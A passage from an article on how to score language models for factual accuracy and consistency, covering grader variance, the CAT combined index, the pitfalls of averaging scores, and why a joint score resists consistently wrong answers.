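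Haas and colleagues found the replies most likely to cause grading trouble by having a grader mark each one ten times and reading the ones whose marks varied most. One question asked who governed the Indian state of Assam from 16 February to 27 May 1949. The reply gave the right name but added that he had served until May 1950. In a linked test, that extra date is a claim about the timeline, and the tester has to decide in advance whether to check it.

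### One number or several

In *CAT*, Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025) argue that testers should evaluate accuracy and consistency independently, even though they also combine the two into an index. A single number makes it easy to rank models, and theirs is one of the more careful versions. They plot how a model's accuracy changes as the required level of consistency rises, then combine the area and shape of the curve into the index.

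Simpler ways of combining the scores can be badly misleading. Averaging the factual and consistency scores gives 70% for both Model 1 and Model 3, although Model 3 gets 30 more pairs right. Giving credit for consistency is especially risky with weak models, because a composite could reward a small model for repeating its mistakes. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports a correlation between accuracy and consistency of 0.79 among models with more than 15 billion parameters but −0.51 among smaller ones.

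If there is room for only one number, the joint score is the safest choice, because a model can't raise it by being consistently wrong. But Models 1 and 2 get the same joint score, even though they would perform very differently in some uses. Suppose someone asks both questions in every pair and discards any pair with contradictory answers. They would keep all 100 of Model 1's pairs, 60 of them wrong, but only 40 of Model 2's, all of them right.
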